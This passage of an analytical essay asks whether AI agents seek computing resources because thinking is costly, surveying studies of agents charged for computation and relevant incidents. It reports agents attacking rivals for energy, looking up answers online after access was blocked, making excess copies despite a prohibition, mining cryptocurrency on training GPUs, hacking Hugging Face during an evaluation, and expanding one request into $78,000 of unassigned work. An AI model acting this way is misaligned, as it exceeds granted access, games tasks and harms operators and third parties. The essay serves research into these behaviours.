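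The extra work required by a narrow goal may well be too small to matter. A paperclip maximiser could put off making paperclips until it had beaten its rivals, and until then it would behave almost exactly as they did. It would need to store a description of paperclips and occasionally revise it, which might take a tiny fraction of its computing power. The essay acknowledges that such an agent could do science and hoard computing power "for now", but argues that its goal might not survive long competition and repeated changes to its own mind.

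The essay treats the possibility of an early, permanent victory as the strongest objection. A system with a narrow goal, such as making paperclips, would need to win only once if it could then prevent any rival from arising. The essay replies that staying in control would take constant thought, because the winner would have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for new threats. That gives the winner a continuing use for intelligence, but doesn't show that it would stop caring about paperclips.

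Some of the essay's predictions are testable. According to the essay, evidence against its view would include a finding that increasingly capable models keep exactly the goals they were trained on, or that agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence.

### Could simple replicators win?

One commenter under the essay objected that selection may work against intelligence. All thinking uses free energy, so selection should penalise detailed models of the world and long deliberation wherever they don't bring in enough to make up for the energy they use, and something fairly stupid can then outcompete something clever. The commenter thought this might help explain why evolution took so long to produce humans.

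Greater intelligence may not always be an advantage. It has seemed to be so far because it has sometimes opened up new sources of energy, but there may not always be another source to find. The commenter imagined a final stage in which "locusts" take over, self-copying space probes with only enough intelligence to spread and consume free energy.

Others replied that intelligence brings in energy as well as using it. One pointed out that humans think more than any other species and control far more energy, and wanted the commenter to show why this wouldn't continue. Another expected a mixture of simple and intelligent agents, and pointed out that more probes would do little to help a side with a bad military strategy.

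An invented example shows when each side would be right. Suppose two kinds of program earn energy by doing work. A clever program earns 12 units a day and uses 10, mostly for thinking, while a simple one earns 4 and uses 1. Making a copy takes 10 units, and every program spends its whole surplus on copies. The clever population grows by 20 per cent a day and the simple one by 30 per cent. After 30 days, one clever program has become about 240 programs and one simple program about 2,600.

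If the clever programs find a source of energy that the simple ones can't use, and it raises their earnings to 15 units, they grow by 50 per cent a day and number about 190,000 after 30 days. If no new source turns up and crowding cuts every program's original earnings by a quarter, the clever ones earn 9 units, less than they use, while the simple ones still have 2 units to spare.

In every case, the programs that spread are those that take in more energy than they use. A program that took in exactly what it used would never make a copy, however clever it was. The commenter's argument therefore separates seeking resources from intelligence, but the programs that spread would still seek resources, even if they thought as little as locusts do.

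The locusts would use nearly all of their energy to make copies, so the energy that thinking uses would not be their reason for acquiring resources. It would only help to explain why they were stupid. They would not need to understand why energy is useful, any more than a plant's roots need to understand water. Selection would make them seek resources, whereas premise 6 attributes this behavior to the agent's own reasons.

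Another reply was that an intelligent agent must be able to think for a long time when necessary, but doesn't have to do so constantly. An agent that thinks only when it is worthwhile saves most of the resources that constant thinking would use, but it still needs resources to maintain the ability. In a monkey, that maintenance accounts for most of the energy the brain uses. An AI system could keep a large model in storage and run a small one most of the time, so the reply works better for AI systems than for animals.

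A separate objection under *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* was that ants do very well without much intelligence because they suit their surroundings, and that huge numbers of small AI agents might similarly beat a few very clever ones. The small agents could copy themselves quickly, using almost no resources, and take useful parts from competitors much more reliably than DNA allows. The reply was that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This reply holds only if the clever agents can act in time, which is less certain against programs that copy themselves in minutes than against ants.

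### Do biological trade-offs bind machines?

There is an older dispute about whether lessons from brains apply to machines at all. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *Wired* that no mind can be good at everything, and that humans might already be near the limit of intelligence. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed the point on his blog, arguing that improving one mental ability usually weakens another, so specialists will beat generalists.

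The essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that many human limits come from our biology. A larger brain would need more energy and produce more heat, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Neurons can't shrink much further without firing at random, and signals between distant parts of the brain are slow. Evolution also shaped human thinking for getting along with other people, which sometimes works against good reasoning. Engineers building AI systems can choose different materials and aim directly at solving problems.

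It also disputes Hoel's evidence. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which we wouldn't expect if being better at one made them worse at the rest. Where two ways of thinking do conflict, a machine might be able to switch between them.

The essay concedes that machines may have trade-offs too, but says we can't find them by studying brains. In the comments, a reader with a background in statistics gave two examples that don't depend on what a mind is made of. Sorting *N* items by comparing them takes on the order of *N* log *N* operations, and there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from a fixed amount of noisy data. Thinking harder can't overcome the second limit, so even a cleverer agent has a use for more data.

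Data centres also face some of the supposedly biological limits, including heat. The IEA expects that by 2027 a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and an AI data centre has to remove as much heat from each rack as 30 gas boilers produce. Companies now face shortages of electricity, grid connections and chips, and the IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. The essay's description of a developing AI as freer from material scarcity than any organism has ever been may still be true of a single program.

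Most of this dispute is about how intelligent machines could become, which doesn't settle whether they would seek resources. The argument from thinking's resource use needs only premise 1, that thinking uses *something*, which is as true of chips as of neurons. If the essay is right that machines could far exceed human intelligence, extra computing power might remain useful for much longer than extra brain tissue did for our ancestors, which would strengthen premise 5 for agents with open-ended problems.

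### When the pattern would carry over

An AI agent would be in much the same position as a wild animal if it held its own budget, needed income to keep running, and had copies that competed with one another.

A budget that the agent can spend and add to is enough to satisfy premise 4. Whatever it spends on thinking is no longer available for the rest of its goal, and it can try to earn more. This doesn't necessarily lead it to acquire much. If an agent has $1,000 and rents a computer for $10 a day, it will finish a ten-day job with $900 left and no need to earn anything.

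If the same agent has to keep running indefinitely, it is also under pressure to find an income, because its money will run out after 100 days. Pausing could relieve most of this pressure. If storing the agent's files cost one cent a day, $1,000 would pay for more than 270 years. The agent would be in an animal's position only if it couldn't wait, perhaps because its goal had a deadline or because nobody would restart it.

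Competition between copies could spread resource-seeking even if most of the original copies had no tendency to seek resources. The copies would have to differ and pass their differences on, since selection cannot act on identical copies. Those that gained more resources than they used, and made further copies with the surplus, would then become more common. As in the example of the clever and simple programs, these copies might think a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether thinking brought in more resources than it used.

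An operator can prevent this by keeping control of the surplus. If the operator takes everything the agents earn and decides how many copies to run, the most useful agents will multiply, as with dairy cattle. If agents keep their earnings and can spend them on running more copies, the agents best at acquiring resources will multiply. A company could cause this unintentionally by letting its agents manage their own accounts to save its staff work.

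## What AI agents do when computation is limited or charged for

In 2025 and 2026, several research teams charged AI agents for computation, or made them gather the energy or money they needed to keep running. Others reported agents that used more computing resources than their tasks required.

An agent may acquire resources because its task calls for them, because training rewarded the habit, or because it imitates people in the text it learned from. Or it may have worked out that it needs more computation to reach its goal. Only this last reason would support premise 6 in the way the argument from the cost of thinking requires.

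### Agents that pay for each decision

In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) let game-playing agents choose when to compute. The ordinary version of their program makes a decision every five frames, or 12 times a second. The new version also chooses how long to repeat each action, from 5 frames to 40, and does almost no computing in between. Each decision reduces its reward by a fixed amount. The researchers set this penalty so high that an agent playing exactly like the ordinary version would lose its entire reward.

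Across 46 Atari games, the charged agents averaged 3.6 decisions a second, less than a third as many as the ordinary agents. After the same number of decisions in training, they scored higher in 75 per cent of the games, with results ranging from 487 per cent better to 30 per cent worse. A slower pace alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since retraining the ordinary agent at a slower fixed rate brought little gain.

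The agents learned to compute when it was most likely to help. In Pong, they made more decisions as the ball approached their paddle and fewer after hitting it. In Breakout, they halved their decision rate early in training, when they played too badly for extra decisions to earn much, then raised it as they improved.

In three games, the researchers also varied the charge from a tenth to ten times its usual level. Agents made fewer decisions as the charge rose. Their scores fell in Breakout and Asterix but not in Pong.

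Training directly rewarded the agents for using less computation, because the reward included a penalty for computation. The agents had no way to obtain more computing power, so, like the underfed mice, they could only think less.

### Thinking budgets for language models

Thinking accounts for most of the cost of running a language model that reasons before it answers. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the median share at 94.7 per cent. Thinking also often makes answers more accurate. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a small Qwen model answered 53.0 per cent of questions correctly with thinking switched off. With thinking on, it answered 77.1 per cent correctly and used 4.5 times as many tokens. These results support premises 1 and 2 for language models.

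A larger budget can make an agent that is short of tokens much more likely to succeed. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes agents that had to build working simulations of electrical circuits. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, one model succeeded in 1 of 48 runs, and it could use up the whole budget before writing anything. With twice the limit, it succeeded in 32 of 62. The larger budget also reduced the energy used per solved task, because a much smaller share of runs failed. This is what premise 3 predicts for an agent that lacks the resource it needs.

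In a separate comparison, telling agents about their budget also reduced the share of runs that hit the limit from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16, and cut the energy used per solved task by about 40 per cent. The task itself adequately explains why the agents used less, since the instructions included the limit and an agent that ignored it was likely to fail.

Models are less careful with computation when nobody gives them a limit. Many have an effort setting that lets the user ask for more or less thinking. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared these settings in eight models. On tasks that a model could solve at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The models didn't stop early when a task turned out to be easy, so the setting worked more like a multiplier on the amount of thinking than an upper limit.

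Turning reasoning off didn't always save money either. One model averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort on tasks it could solve at every setting. The extra calls made running it without reasoning 4.6 times as expensive. An agent that thinks too little before acting can use more computing overall.

More thinking also led one model to look for outside help more often. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official solution in a software project's history on 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 per cent at the second-highest setting. After the researchers removed the solutions and blocked most internet access, the model still tried to find answers online in 9.1 per cent of tasks at low effort and 68.2 per cent at the higher setting. A shortage of computation can't explain this, since the model searched more when it could think more. Finding the answer was an easy way to complete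 the task, and training that rewards passing tests could have reinforced this behaviour.

Models are also bad at estimating how much thinking they need. Sun and colleagues found that models couldn't reliably choose an effort level from a task's description. It worked better to start at the lowest level and switch to the highest only if a check showed that the answer was wrong. This solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents asked to predict their own token use systematically underestimated it.

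This is a problem for premise 6, because an agent can't act on a need for computation that it doesn't recognise, and an agent that underestimates its need will also underestimate its reason to acquire more.

### Simulations in which agents gather energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents on a grid with scattered food. The design follows Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation. Moving uses two units of energy, staying still uses one, and each piece of food provides 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. The instructions described these rules and the available actions but gave the agents no goal.

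The agents gathered food anyway. A lone GPT-4.1 agent collected nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. In larger groups, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

The researchers then put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 per cent of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so each model probably had only six trials, with GPT-4o attacking in five.

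In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always headed for it when the route was safe, but did so in only a third of trials when the route crossed deadly poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro headed for it every time despite the poison, so the assigned task outweighed survival for some of the more capable models.

Masumori and Ikegami think the models learned to value survival from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. When they added a sentence telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent. The sentence didn't change how much energy the agent had or needed, so an agent reasoning only from its need for energy should have attacked just as often. The drop makes more sense if the model learned its behaviour from human writing and the added sentence made it follow different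 patterns in that text. The researchers, however, took the drop as a sign that the original attacks reflected a real survival instinct.

The experiment also can't show whether agents act differently when thinking uses energy, because only their moves used energy. An agent could deliberate for pages without losing any.

### Charging language models for their tokens

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small language models earned energy by answering exam questions and used some for every token they generated. They could also donate energy or do nothing. A model that ran out stopped until another model donated some to it.

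The main version charged larger models more energy per token. Another version charged every model the same lower rate, so comparing the two shows how the models responded to the change. Dividing the energy each model used by its rate gives a rough measure of how much it thought. The figures below are for agents told to maximise their own energy.

| Model | Higher price relative to lower | Energy used per round, lower price | Energy used per round, higher price | Approximate change in tokens |
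|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 2 times | 65.5 | 126.9 | −3% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2 times | 54.9 | 104.1 | −5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2 times | 70.9 | 140.2 | −1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.8 times | 114.7 | 329.9 | +2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3 times | 153.3 | 451.1 | −2% |

The models hardly changed how much they thought, even when each token used two or three times as much energy. They didn't try to earn much more either. The reward for a hard question was four times that for an easy one, but hard questions made up 38 per cent of attempts at both the lower and higher rates of energy use per token. The two largest models ran out of energy in every run at the higher rate and in none at the lower one.

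Those two models did nothing in 10 and 14 per cent of rounds at the higher price, compared with none at the lower price. But they stopped so early that these percentages represent only about seven rounds for one and four for the other, across five runs. Like the guppies' feeding test, the experiment could easily have missed a modest response. Larger models might also respond more.

We can learn little about instrumental goals from the agents' efforts to gain energy, because the instructions made energy their goal. When Hansen and colleagues told the agents to maximise the whole group's energy instead, one model spent 29 per cent of its actions donating. No agent donated when told to maximise its own energy. They also gave agents a way to sabotage other agents' work that used little energy, but only one model used it, four times in all.

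### Agents with real budgets

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents real money and internet access for about twelve weeks. Every call to a language model used some of an agent's budget, and the researchers treated running out of money as death. The agents started with $600 and had to earn more to keep going.

None of the agents earned enough to cover its costs, and the researchers began providing $15 a day. Around day 85, an agent named sami made the first sale, a book of its own essays for $5, a third of one day's allowance. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs, including model calls, tools and cloud computing, and these agents were far from meeting that definition.

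When they ran short, the agents saved money, waited and tried other ways to earn. At first, a timer woke the agent sami every five minutes, even at night, which used most of its daily budget. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it. The researchers saw no attempts to seize resources or escape the experiment's limits.

It is hard to know how much of this came from the agents' own reasoning. The software's original instructions included a rule against pursuing self-preservation or acquiring resources. The researchers removed that rule and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. Unprompted activity rose steeply afterwards. The agents could also find out about the project, so some may have been acting as they thought artificial life should.

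Masumori and colleagues noticed that a model could be good at solving problems it was given but much worse at finding problems whose solutions would help it keep running. This is further evidence against assuming that capable agents will act on every reason they have to acquire resources.

### Tests for goals that nobody assigned

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested for instrumental goals more directly in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, using a benchmark of 76 tasks covering behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception. They tested one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training to see when the behaviour appeared. A second language model judged whether each answer showed instrumental reasoning.

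| Stage of training | Answers showing instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

The rate ended below its starting point, whereas it should have kept rising if reinforcement learning steadily taught models to pursue instrumental goals. The training rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics and coding problems. It may have taught the model to concentrate on those problems without giving it a reason to seek power. Imitation plausibly explains the 25 per cent rate before reinforcement learning began.

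The peak is less certain than the final decline, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of answers at step 200, but on 88 per cent at the end. The test also measures what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do. None of the benchmark's categories specifically covers acquiring computing power, although hacking and self-copying could both provide it.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested what agents did with computing resources they could control. Each agent managed an online service and had to keep it responding quickly when demand rose. The agent could start extra copies of itself to share the work. In ten trials per model, the researchers counted how often an agent made more copies than the task required.

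Claude Sonnet 4 made two copies per trial on average and never made too many. Qwen-2.5-72B averaged 6.6 and made too many every time. The task explains why both models made copies, but not why their numbers differed. Qwen may have made extra copies as a safety margin, since it gave up nothing by making them. Training could also have given the two models different habits.

Two Qwen3 models made excess copies less often with reasoning switched on. The rate fell from 70 to 50 per cent in the smaller model and from 100 to 80 per cent in the larger one. Each difference is only two trials out of ten, but the results give no support to the idea that reasoning caused the excess. If the extra copies came from careful reasoning about a need for computation, we might expect more reasoning to produce more of them.

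Zhang and colleagues also forbade agents from using the cluster's computing resources. OpenAI's o4-mini had made excess copies in 60 per cent of trials, but now made none. The larger Qwen3 model without reasoning still made them in 70 per cent. The instruction conflicted with the task, since an agent couldn't start a copy without using those resources.

Researchers can also look for instrumental goals by threatening models with shutdown. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 test cases with such pressures in *Survive at All Costs*. These tests can reveal dangerous behaviour, but a model that misbehaves to avoid shutdown isn't necessarily doing so because thinking uses resources.

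### Agents that took computing power

The clearest reported case of an agent taking computing power for a purpose it wasn't assigned involved ROME, a model built for coding and other long tasks. Its developers describe it in *Let It Flow* (2025). According to passages quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*, the agent diverted some of its available processors to mining cryptocurrency. The developers reported that the mining was neither in the task instructions nor needed for the task.

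The mining resembles the resource-seeking that Omohundro predicted, but it left the agent with less computing power for thinking while it mined. A need for computation could explain the mining only if the agent planned to spend the money it made on more computing later, and the quoted passages don't mention such a plan. Imitation is at least as plausible an explanation, since people have written a lot about mining cryptocurrency. Training might also have accidentally strengthened the behaviour if the agent happened to mine during attempts that earned a reward.

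In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI found that agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time and reasoning tokens. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that an instruction to solve a task had turned into something clearly unintended. He distinguished this from a model developing its own malicious goals.

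The agents' assigned task seems to explain this case better than a need for computation, because they already had unusually large thinking budgets. These budgets may have made things worse by letting the agents keep trying after smaller ones would have run out.

The news report *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes a coding agent that turned one request to check a user interface into 826 additional tasks, using tokens worth an estimated $78,000. The agent had no spending limit, and someone else paid for the tokens. The extra tasks included work on other parts of the software, so the agent seems to have expanded its assignment and then used the computing that the larger assignment needed.

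### An experiment to isolate the cost of thinking

Researchers could test whether agents reason from their own need for computation by holding an agent's goal fixed and varying only the price of thinking and who pays it. They could then see whether the agent acquires more resources or thinks less.

Suppose an agent's goal is to answer as many questions correctly as it can in 20 turns. It starts with 100 credits, which are useful only for paying for thinking. In each turn, it can think carefully and always be right, guess without thinking and be right half the time, or collect 20 credits. Collecting must require no thought, because otherwise raising the price of thinking would also make credits more expensive to collect.

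| Price of careful thought | Who pays | Turns spent collecting | Careful answers | Guesses | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 credits | Agent | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 credits | Agent | 3 | 16 | 1 | 16.5 |
| 50 credits | Agent | 0 | 2 | 18 | 11 |
| Any of these | Experimenter | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

An agent that cares only about correct answers should collect credits at the middle price. It should not collect them at the low price, because it already has enough, or at the high price, because 20 credits buy too little thinking to make up for a lost turn. It should never collect credits when the experimenter pays.

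An agent that collected credits at every price, no matter who paid, would more likely be following a habit from training or imitating people who save money. Researchers could check for imitation by changing the wording but not the rules, as Masumori and Ikegami did with their game sentence. They could check for habit by announcing halfway through that credits no longer buy thinking. An agent that collected credits because it reasoned that it needed computation should then stop at once.

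No published study appears to have tested whether charging agents for computation makes them seek resources. Orenstein and colleagues varied the price of computation, but their agents couldn't acquire more. Masumori and Ikegami let agents gather energy but didn't charge them for thinking. The Energy Society comes closest, since its agents could earn energy and paid different prices for their tokens. But energy was also their goal, and they always paid for their own tokens.
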